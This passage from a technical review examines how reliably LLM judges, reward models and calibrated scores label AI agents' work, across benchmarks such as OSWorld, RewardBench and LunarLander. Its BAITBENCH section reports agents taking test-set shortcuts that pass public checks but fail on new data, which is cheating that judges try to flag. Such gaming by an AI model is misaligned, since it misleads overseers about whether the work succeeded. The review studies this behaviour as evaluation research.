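Sun and colleagues also compared their judges with the hand-written checkers of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checkers on nearly 90% of phone runs but only about three-quarters of desktop runs. On OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge accepted and the checker rejected. Agreement fell from 76% to 57% once runs exceeded 16 steps, and the share of runs that only the judge accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to lenient judges, which can't confirm that a long task was completed from its last five screenshots.

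However, some of the disputed runs were probably successes. Lù and colleagues found that the official rules of five web benchmarks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. Such errors can change agents' rankings. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42% and Qwen2.5-VL 33%.

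The rules still had higher precision than any of the judges, at 83.8%. With a base rate of 27%, that implies a false-positive rate of about 4% and a J of about 0.52. For the GPT-4o judge, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 13% and a J of about 0.70. The judge therefore separated successes from failures better overall, although a larger share of the runs it accepted were failures.

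*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and concluded that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was broken. One broken task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The study sampled only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the benchmarks passed a failed run. For 46 of the runs, the final label came from two language models that agreed, and these labels may also be lenient.

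The audit found that eight of the 57 OSWorld runs marked as failures (14%) had actually succeeded. Mistakes at that rate could explain at most 14 of the 37 percentage points of disputed acceptances on long OSWorld runs, even if the checker had marked every one of those runs as failed. The judges' apparent leniency would disappear only if the checker's error rate were much higher on long runs.

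## Score cut-offs and outcomes close to the boundary

A labeller can be too lenient or too strict, or it can fail to distinguish outcomes on either side of the boundary in the task definition when they lie very close to it. A better score cut-off reduces errors of leniency or strictness, but no cut-off can separate outcomes that the labeller scores the same.

### How a cut-off trades one error for another

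Suppose a judge rates 20 outcomes from 0 to 10, and half of them are truly good.

| Rating | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |

A cut-off of 9 accepts only the top row. Lowering it to 7 adds three good outcomes and one bad one, and lowering it to 5 adds two more good ones and three more bad ones. The accuracy columns below show how accuracy changes with the share of good outcomes if good and bad outcomes keep receiving the same ratings.

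| Cut-off | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Youden's J | Accuracy, 10% good | Accuracy, 50% good | Accuracy, 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 64% | 80% | 96% |

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. It starts at (0, 0), where the labeller rejects everything, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. Random labels lie on the diagonal between these points, and J is a point's height above that diagonal, as Collot and colleagues note.

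The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank outcomes, regardless of the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC is 0.935, while random scores would give 0.5. Subtracting two points from every rating would leave the AUC unchanged but could make many labels wrong at a fixed cut-off.

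The table also shows why the most accurate cut-off depends on the base rate $b$. Lowering the cut-off by one step raises the true-positive rate by some amount $\Delta\text{TPR}$ and the false-positive rate by $\Delta\text{FPR}$. Accuracy improves only if

$$b\cdot\Delta\text{TPR} > (1-b)\cdot\Delta\text{FPR}$$

Changing the cut-off raises J whenever $\Delta\text{TPR} > \Delta\text{FPR}$, regardless of $b$. In the example, the most accurate cut-off is 9 when less than 25% of outcomes are good, 7 when 25% to 60% are good, and 5 when more than 60% are good, but J is always highest at 7.

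The most accurate cut-off depends on the base rate, which rises as the policy improves during training. When the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the most accurate cut-off is 9. By the time it succeeds 90% of the time, that cut-off is only 55% accurate and leaves half of the successes unrewarded. The cut-off that maximises J does not change, provided that the policy's new failures are no harder to recognise than its old ones. But J gives equal weight to the two error rates. When 10% of outcomes are good, more than half of the rewards at a cut-off of 7 go to bad outcomes, and a user who finds that unacceptable may still prefer 9.

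Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off that maximises J, using a separate set of labelled outcomes from the set used to measure the judge's accuracy. A few labels may not be enough to identify the best cut-off. With 15 good and 15 bad outcomes, a cut-off of 5 would look at least as good as 7 about a third of the time by chance. With 100 of each, this would happen about 6% of the time.

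### Judges that answer only yes or no

A judge that outputs only a verdict still has a cut-off, though nobody chose it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing two such judges means comparing two arbitrary points on two different curves. On OSReward, the benchmark of computer-use runs, GPT-5.2 was much stricter than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both could lie on the same ROC curve, so the gap in J (0.65 against 0.78) might reflect only this difference in strictness.

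As a remedy, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes asking each judge for a graded verdict and applying the cut-off oneself, with the same rule for every judge. This works even with a commercial model whose internal probabilities are hidden.

Prompt wording can also shift a judge's implicit cut-off. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models as judges, using three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and could see the reference answers. Replacing a minimal prompt with a long one that included principles and examples lowered average accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.0%, but it reduced the share of errors that were wrong acceptances from 81.3% to 52.4%. Lower reasoning effort affected neither accuracy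 nor the balance of errors.

The choice of judge model mattered more. Wrong acceptances made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured answers from its own model family.

Training can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues first trained their small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, on verdicts that strong judges agreed on, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. The reinforcement learning made the judge stricter but barely changed its overall ability to separate successes from failures. Its accuracy on held-out runs of this kind rose from about 70% to 77%, but a stricter cut-off alone would raise accuracy on a set that is mostly failures.

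### Ranking quality and rating it

OSReward also tests whether judges can grade how well an agent did a task. For each of the 440 successful runs, people rated the agent's *alignment* (whether it avoided side effects beyond the request) and *efficiency* (whether it took a direct route). Sun and colleagues scored the judges' ratings by macro-recall, which is the balanced accuracy of the levels as the judge wrote them, and by AUC, which measures only whether better runs received higher ratings. A judge that gave every run the same rating would score 50 on both.

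| Judge | Mean AUC | Mean macro-recall | Gap | Macro-recall, alignment | Macro-recall, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 3.2 | 58.7 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 4.8 | 52.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.9 | 57.9 | 4.0 | 53.2 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.8 | 59.5 | 1.3 | 47.6 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8 | 56.0 | −0.2 | 50.6 | 61.5 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 58.5 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

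Most judges ranked the runs more accurately than they rated them, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the cut-offs between rating levels are miscalibrated. The miscalibration was worst for alignment, where judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. OS-Shepherd-9B had the largest gap between ranking and rating accuracy. Taken at face value, its ratings were no better than giving every run the same rating, but they contained some information about how the runs should be ranked.

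Better cut-offs would not make these ratings accurate. AUC and macro-recall differ by less than five points for the five commercial judges, and not at all for Gemini 3 Flash. Even the best AUC, 66.7, means that a judge ranks a better run above a worse one only about two times in three. The comparison is also coarse, because the human labels had two levels on each axis. If a judge also used only two levels, AUC and macro-recall would be identical, so the difference must come from the judge's third level or from successful runs that the judge called failures and therefore did not rate.

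### Calibrating scores with human labels

A score is *calibrated* if outcomes with a score of 0.7 are good 70% of the time. Calibration methods learn a correction from outcomes that people have labelled. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, describes two common ones. Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and a shift $c$ to the log-odds of the original probability $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + c$$

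With $a = 0.5$ and $c = -1$, an overconfident score of 0.9 becomes 0.52. Beta calibration fits separate slopes for $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$, so it can correct high scores more than low ones. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases.

A correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the best cut-offs easy to find. A cut-off of 0.5 maximises accuracy, and a cut-off equal to the base rate maximises J. In the example above, three of the four outcomes rated 7 were good, so their calibrated score is 0.75. If only 10% of all outcomes were good instead of 50%, the odds would fall from 3 to $3 \times 0.1/0.9 = 1/3$, and the score to 0.25. That is below 0.5 but above 0.1, so rejecting these outcomes would maximise accuracy, while accepting them would maximise J. Calibrated scores therefore need updating as the policy improves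 and the base rate changes.

The target of the correction also matters. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings, counting a response as acceptable if it scored 7 or higher. With raw scores, the share of responses the judges accepted differed from the share people accepted by a median of 24 percentage points and a maximum of 58. Correcting the scores to match the average human rating, but keeping the cut-off at 7, reduced the median error to about 11 points. Calibrating directly to people's accept-or-reject decisions reduced it to 0.0.

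The last result says little about individual labels. A constant that ignored the judge altogether also achieved a median error of 0.0, because matching the overall share accepted does not require knowing which responses deserve it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise uses human labels to correct a judge's reported rates. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of outcomes, the true success rate is

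$$b = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

If a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 accepts 40% of runs, then about 29% of runs succeeded. A researcher can use this corrected estimate to track a policy's progress, but the policy still receives the uncorrected labels.

Li studied how many labels it takes to calibrate a whole panel of judges on benchmarks of answer pairs. Before calibration, the five most accurate judges gave better verdicts than the full panel of 38. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, the five were 79% accurate together, compared with 74% for the full panel. After beta calibration, the full panel's probabilities had the lower log-loss (the cross-entropy used to train reward models). Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time can help, because one can reverse its votes once its error rate is known. On RewardBench, a benchmark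 for reward models, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a log-loss of 0.01, and the five best judges needed more than 300. Li suggests using at least about 30 labels.

The reported losses are surprisingly low. The full panel's log-loss on JudgeBench is 0.016. Each pair whose predicted probability is on the wrong side of 0.5 adds at least 0.69 to the total, so at most 2.3% of pairs can be wrong in this way. Rescaling one combined score would rarely raise accuracy from 74% to almost 98%. It could if nearly every pair in the data had the same correct label, because the calibrator could then predict that label whatever the judges' scores. Until someone rules this out, the reported numbers of labels are a weak guide to how many a new task would need.

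*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) is more cautious about large panels, because each added judge requires more labels to fit and check the combined score. A calibration also may not carry over to another task. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) calibrates a judge's ratings by matching their quantiles to those of human ratings. If the judge's top fifth of ratings starts at 9 and the human top fifth starts at 7, a 9 becomes a 7. The paper describes fitting one correction across different tasks or rubrics as an unsolved problem.

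### Using the probability of each rating

A language model that writes "8" has also assigned probabilities to the other ratings. For one answer, a judge might assign probabilities of 0.5 to 8, 0.4 to 7 and 0.1 to 6. For another, it might assign 0.5 to 8, 0.4 to 9 and 0.1 to 7. The written rating is 8 both times, but the probability-weighted means are 7.4 and 8.3.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's distribution over ratings with its single most likely rating, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The mean was more accurate at identifying the better of two answers in 92 of 120 comparisons between the two methods. When each judge rated answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without explaining its reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from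 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Much of the benefit of using the mean rating instead of the most likely one came from breaking ties. Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same most likely rating in 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 69% of these. Asking for ratings from 1 to 99 did not remove the ties, and with GPT-4o it slightly increased them. Having the model reason in writing before rating concentrated the probabilities on fewer ratings, which left less information in the mean and lowered Llama's accuracy using the mean from 79.3% to 72.7%.

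These results are for ranking pairs. For single outcomes, the mean rating allows many more cut-offs than a whole-number rating, but someone still has to choose one. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the four judge models in this study are now old.

### A misplaced boundary and a blurred one

When a task definition contains a number, an experimenter can measure how a labeller behaves near it. Let $x$ be the offer in the Ultimatum Game as a percentage of the money, and suppose the judge treats it as acceptable with probability

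$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the point at which the judge is equally likely to say yes or no, and $s$ measures how gradually that probability changes around it. If the true payoff threshold is 30%, a judge with $m = 35\%$ and $s = 0$ is consistent but wrong about every offer between 30% and 35%. A judge with $m = 30\%$ and $s = 3$ points has the right boundary but sometimes mislabels offers on either side of it. If offers are evenly spread over the whole range, its expected error is $2s\ln 2$, or 4.2%.

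| Judge | Errors, offers from 0 to 100% | Errors, offers from 25% to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced boundary ($m = 35\%$, no blur) | 5% | 50% |
| Blurred boundary ($m = 30\%$, $s = 3$ points) | 4.2% | 31% |

The two judges have almost the same overall accuracy, and both are much less accurate when most test cases are close to the boundary. Labelled examples could reveal the misplaced boundary. A new cut-off could correct it if the judge's scores rise with the offer, but would not make a blurred boundary sharper.

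Kwon and colleagues varied a payoff threshold on a small scale, with 30% and 60% rules and 10- and 100-dollar rules. A literature search found no study that does this systematically with current models. The closest is *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), which varied images in small steps across a category boundary. On a scale of shapes between angular and round, Qwen's answers switched at 0.73 and Gemma 3's at 0.38, so two models can use very different cut-offs for the same ordinary word. But the images had no payoffs, and the task gave the models no threshold to apply.

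### Crashes that are hard to tell apart

In the LunarLander simulation, a policy fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trained policies on this task using only comparisons between attempts, some of them from a language model that read short descriptions of each flight. Each attempt's *return*, the total reward from a given point onward, determined the true order. The results therefore show how accuracy varies with the gap between two outcomes while the task definition stays the same.

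Before training anything, Yu tested two Gemini 3.5 models on 6,792 pairs of attempts. Ranking the attempts against each other was 64% to 66% accurate, compared with 55% to 57% for rating each one from 0 to 10. The stronger model gave so many ratings of 0 or 9 that half of its pairs tied. The rankings were essentially perfect when one lander had crashed and the other had not, but every method was close to chance when the two returns were nearly equal.

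Some apparent errors came from the task definition. The models agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time when comparing a lander that had come to rest with one that had run out of time. In 76% of the timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The judge's instructions did not mention that condition.

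Yu then added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, picked the left landing in 98% of left-against-right pairs. But in the first training experiment, the policy crashed in every episode of all five runs. A policy almost always crashes early in training, so the judge had to compare crashes with each other. The descriptions it was given omitted the speed and leg contact that distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. Adding these details raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78 on pairs of crashes whose returns differed by at least 20, but accuracy stayed at 0.53 on pairs that differed by less than 5.

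With the improved descriptions, the policy learned the new requirement, and 99% of the episodes that did not end in a crash finished on the left. But only 27% of all episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect. Another 30% crashed, and the remaining 43% ran out of time. If some of the landers that ran out of time were standing on the pad with their engines firing, they would have qualified as good landings under the judge's instructions.

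Yu attributes the gap to the nearly tied crashes, but the paper's simulations suggest that mistakes on clearer cases may matter more. On the original task, flipping about 25% of the comparisons lowered the final return from 262 to 258 when the flips were mainly among near-ties, and to 70 when they were random. The judge got 22% of the clearly different crash pairs wrong, which resembles the random flips. Its errors may also have been biased in one direction instead of cancelling out.

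### Where judges disagree about the line

Sometimes the task definition leaves the boundary vague. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three data-modelling tasks with shortcuts that raise the score on public test data but fail on new data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each agent's solution was cheating. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 and 0.94 on two of the tasks but only 0.52 on the third.

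In that third task, the features are random and every label is a coin flip, so no method has an expected accuracy above 50% without cheating. The judges had to decide how far above 50% a score must be to count as evidence of cheating. In the smallest datasets, the public test has only 20 rows, and guessing scores 60% or more about a quarter of the time. Claude flagged 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%, a difference Prasad and colleagues attribute to different noise thresholds.

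The counts largely support this explanation. If the judges differed only in their cut-offs, GPT-5.4 would have flagged all 49 runs that Claude flagged, and it flagged 41 of them. The low kappa also overstates the disagreement, because kappa falls when one verdict is rare. The judges gave the same verdict on 86.4% of runs, which would correspond to a kappa of 0.73 if each had flagged half of them. These figures don't show which judge was more accurate. On 25 mostly difficult cases with clear human labels, each matched the human verdict 19 times.

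Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar concentration of errors. Their judges were 96.5% accurate overall but only 64.4% accurate on 47 ambiguous answers, with individual models ranging from 33.7% to 81.4%. Those answers made up 8% of the test and accounted for 79% of all errors. Two judges that differed only in the underlying model gave opposite verdicts on 36.5% of the ambiguous answers.

Part of this drop follows from how the researchers defined ambiguity. They called an answer ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on it, and a person then decided the correct label. For all other answers, they used the majority verdict as the correct label, so accuracy on them could not fall below 90%. A mistake that nearly every judge made would have counted as correct. The 64.4% is therefore a fair measure of accuracy on answers that divided the judges, but not of how accuracy changes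 with distance from a known threshold.

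## Which labellers still work when the task definition changes

Moving a score cut-off makes a labeller stricter or more lenient, but it can't make the labeller apply an unrelated rule. Larger changes to a task definition come in three kinds. The first is *new tasks under the same criterion*, such as judging computer-use agents on unfamiliar websites when success still means that the agent did what the user asked. The second is a *new criterion for the same outcomes*, such as whether those runs had side effects. The third is a *new form of judgment*, such as choosing the better of two runs instead of accepting or rejecting one.

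A labeller that is perfect for one criterion can be useless for another. Suppose a network perfectly labels whether Alice gets more points than Bob in Deal or No Deal negotiations, which is the competitive rule. A new user wants a versatile Alice, who never repeats a proposal. If winning is independent of repeating proposals, the network accepts versatile and repetitive negotiations equally often, so its Youden's J falls from 1 to 0 at every cut-off. The user then has to collect new labels and train the network further, whereas with a prompted judge they only have to replace the few explained examples in the prompt.

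| Labeller | New tasks, same criterion | New criterion | New form of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Only the new task's instruction | New wording or examples in the prompt | A new prompt |
| Scalar reward model | Nothing, if its scores carry over | New labels and more training | Nothing to compare two outcomes, a cut-off to accept or reject one |
| Fine-tuned judge | Nothing, if its verdicts carry over | In principle, a new instruction | In principle, a new instruction |

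The words "in principle" matter, because fine-tuned judges have often failed to follow a new instruction.

### From grading one answer to comparing two

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. GPT-4 was prompted to judge without fine-tuning.

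| Judge | Trained to | JudgeLM's test, pairs | PandaLM's test, pairs | Prometheus's test, single grades (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Compare | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Compare | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Compare and grade | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | Grade | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | – | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

On their own formats, JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 and Prometheus beat it. GPT-4 had supplied the reference labels for both of those tests, so the scores partly measure how well the two smaller judges had learned to imitate it. On each other's format, both did far worse than GPT-4.

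Prometheus failed partly because of the format and partly because it misjudged the answers. When the researchers had it grade each answer separately and compared the two grades, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, closing half of the gap to GPT-4. On two other comparison tests, this closed about a third and about three-quarters of the gap. Auto-J did best on the other judges' tests and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own. Its training on both formats may have helped, but so may its size, which is nearly twice PandaLM's.

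Huang, Qu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had turned these language models into classifiers for a single task. As evidence, they trained one model to write its verdicts, a second copy to output only a class, and a much smaller classifier called DeBERTa. On JudgeLM's test, the three were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% accurate. The ability to write therefore barely improved accuracy on familiar data, but these results don't show whether it helps on unfamiliar data.

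Their remedy was to have the fine-tuned judge label everything and GPT-4 relabel the cases in which the fine-tuned judge gave its verdict a low probability. This combination matched GPT-4's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tests with half as many GPT-4 calls.

### Applying a new criterion

The same study tested whether fine-tuned judges could switch to a new criterion when instructed to. Auto-J and Prometheus labelled answers for factual errors, toxicity or safety, once with a prompt about that criterion and once with their usual general prompt. In eight of nine comparisons, the judge was 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points less accurate with the specific prompt. Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

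The ninth comparison, on SALAD-Bench, doesn't fit that conclusion. The judge picks the safer of two responses, and the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Auto-J could evidently use a new criterion in at least one setting. GPT-4 still did better, at 98.8%, and it led Auto-J by 7 to 21 points on the other four tests.

Worked examples did not help the fine-tuned judges either. Adding two to four of them to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. The paper says that examples helped proprietary models a lot, but its results are mixed. GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 75.8% to 64.9% with examples. The examples illustrated the existing criterion, so the experiment does not show how well either kind of judge would learn a new criterion from examples.

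A prompted judge needs no training for a new criterion, but someone still has to find a prompt that works. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how often judges picked the correct answer over an incorrect one. Claude 3.5 was 68% accurate on average with one widely used judging prompt and 59% with another, and in mathematics it was 86% and 63% accurate. The criterion and the answers were the same for both prompts, so a user who writes a prompt for a new criterion should first test it on some labelled outcomes.

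A scalar reward model can't be given a judging instruction, but it does receive the request being answered, which can contain its own rule. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 160 requests with an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Only one of the four answers to each request obeys the constraint, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, chose the right answer 66.3% of the time. Prompted as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 61.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4 was right 41.9% of the time.

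This suggests that adding a new criterion to the request before the scalar model scores the answer may work as a shortcut. The benchmark does not test this, because its constraints were already in the request when the answers were written. A user with a new criterion wants to relabel answers to a request that never mentioned it.

### Scalar models and fine-tuned judges on unfamiliar data

Fine-tuned judges are also known as generative reward models, because they write their verdicts. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a Bradley-Terry model and an untrained judge, all based on Llama-3.1-8B. One fine-tuned judge gave only its verdict, and another reasoned in writing first. To train the one that reasoned, the researchers sampled many written explanations for pairs with known labels, then raised the probability of explanations that led to the right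 verdict relative to those that led to the wrong one.

In one experiment, the training pairs came from UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems. The researchers tested the models on held-out pairs from the same source and on RewardBench. The judges' scores are majority votes over 32 replies.

| Labeller | UltraInteract (familiar) | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other topics |
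|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | About 94% | Below 50% | – |
| Fine-tuned judge, verdict only | About 94% | 70.8% | – |
| Fine-tuned judge, with reasoning | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |
| Prompted judge, with reasoning | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |

The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell from about 94% to below chance on new reasoning problems. The criterion was roughly the same, since the better answer is usually the one with the correct solution, so new problems and new styles of answer were enough to cause the drop. Both judges that reasoned in writing were more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on these problems. On other topics, where the criterion also changed, the prompted judge was the most accurate, and training on reasoning problems had lowered the fine-tuned judge's accuracy by three points.

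The differences were smaller after training on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of about 61,000 pairs. On familiar data, the trained models scored about 73 to 74% and the prompted judge 67.8%. On RewardBench, the judge with reasoning scored 81.9% and the verdict-only judge 78.9%. The prompted judge's score there appears in the paper as both 75.2% and 77.8%. According to the abstract, prompted judges trailed Bradley-Terry models by 9 to 36% on familiar data. These are relative differences, and the gaps were about 6 and 25 percentage points.

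Reasoning did not guarantee that a fine-tuned judge would generalise. Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on explanations from a model that had been given the correct verdict. This judge matched the best reasoning judge on familiar data but did worse on RewardBench than the model without fine-tuning. They suspect that the explanations were too unlike the judge's own reasoning, so on new problems it wrote explanations different from those it was trained on.

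By 2025, scalar models were doing much better on new material. About 70% of the requests in RewardBench 2 are unpublished messages from real users. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, had the highest average, 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each judge, one for choosing among the four answers and one for rating each separately, and reported the better result. Gemini was far better than Skywork at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%), while Skywork led on factual accuracy, safety and staying on topic. These are standard qualities for a reward model to assess, so the benchmark mostly tests new tasks rather than new criteria.

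Results in *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) favour fine-tuned judges when the test becomes harder. The paper compares scores on RewardBench with scores on RM-Bench, which checks whether a model still prefers the better content when the style of the answers varies. Scores on RM-Bench were 17 to 36 points lower for four scalar models, 14 to 23 points lower for three prompted judges, and 8 to 15 points lower for nine fine-tuned judges. However, the prompted judges were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so these results are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

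Two of the nine are the paper's own RIGHTDIFF judges. A RIGHTDIFF judge lists the differences between two answers, marks which ones matter, writes a rubric from those, and applies it to both answers before giving its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter version had the highest average over the two benchmarks, 81.1% compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o. Because the judge writes its own rubric, the results don't show whether it would follow one from a user.

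### Why the method of scoring matters

A language model can also act as a reward model without a scoring layer or a written verdict. Its score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is based on how much more likely training has made that answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model's probability of writing the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Such *implicit* reward models tend to generalise worse than models with a scoring layer, even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to implicit models relying more on the exact words of the answers.

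The simplest case has answers of one token. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers $h$, and each token $a$ has its own list $u_a$. The probability of $a$ is proportional to $e^{u_a\cdot h}$, so the difference between the scores of two answers $a$ and $b$ is

$$r(x,a)-r(x,b) = \beta\big[(u_a-u_b)\cdot h-(u_a^{\text{ref}}-u_b^{\text{ref}})\cdot h\big]$$

Suppose the model is trained to score "Yes" above "No" with $h$ fixed. Each training step changes only the lists for "Yes" and "No". The two terms in the brackets remain equal for "Sure" and "Nope", so their scores stay tied and the model's accuracy on this pair is 50% however long it trains.

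A scoring layer computes $w\cdot h_{x,y}$ instead, where $h_{x,y}$ represents the prompt and the answer together. Each training step moves $w$ towards the representation of "Yes" and away from that of "No". If the language model represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly, the score of "Sure" rises too.

An implicit model can do worse than chance on longer answers, because making one wording more likely can make other wordings with the same meaning less likely. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds scored 100% on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the models with a scoring layer still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%.

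The result was less extreme with ordinary data. The researchers trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Scoring layers were usually more accurate than implicit models when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. The weakness of implicit models is therefore new wording more than new subjects. This could matter even under a fixed task definition if the policy's writing style changes during training.

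Razin and colleagues tested an implicit model on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the scoring layer, but could not produce a single one. This is evidence against another explanation, that an implicit model must learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them.

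None of this counts against a fine-tuned judge that is asked whether an answer is good and whose probability of "Yes" is used as the score. That score is also a token probability, but the token is part of the verdict, not the answer. The study found that such judges behave like models with a scoring layer.

### Reward models on new agent tasks

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on three agent tasks (online shopping, household chores and science experiments in text simulations) and tested them on these and six others, including mazes, text adventures and software tool use. All nine tasks had essentially the same criterion, which was how much of the task the agent completed.

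The agent explored many branches of each training task, and the model with a scoring layer learned to predict the average final result of the branches passing through each point. The researchers also trained an implicit model and prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge. In the test, the agent made five attempts at each task, and each labeller picked one. The scores below measure the agent's success with the chosen attempt, not labelling accuracy.

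| How the attempt was chosen | All nine tasks | Mean of the six new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt, no labeller | 52.7 | 47.0 |
| Model with a scoring layer | 61.5 | 56.7 |
| Implicit model | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 49.8 |

The model with a scoring layer improved results on five of the six new tasks and worsened them on one, a set of planning puzzles. The implicit model beat the prompted judge overall only because of the three tasks it had trained on. The single attempt always used the agent's most likely action, while the five attempts were partly random and may have been worse on average. A labeller that scored below the single attempt could therefore still have chosen among the five better than chance. The prompted judge was small and is now old, so the experiment provides little evidence about current prompted judges.

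Reward models trained on one task often helped with others. One trained only on shopping raised the agent's score on science experiments by 16 points. Fine-tuning the agent itself on a single task lowered its score on each of the other two by 8 to 44 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an agent makes unfamiliar actions less likely, whereas a reward model only has to predict a number.

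Although the reward model was trained only on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent, it also raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter agent from 62.4 to 74.9. It did not carry over to mathematics and programming, where using it to choose among five answers changed scores by no more than two points in either direction compared with a single attempt. The researchers present this as a sign that the model could serve as a general-purpose reward model, but so small a change does not show that it can recognise good answers in those subjects.

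### OS-Shepherd

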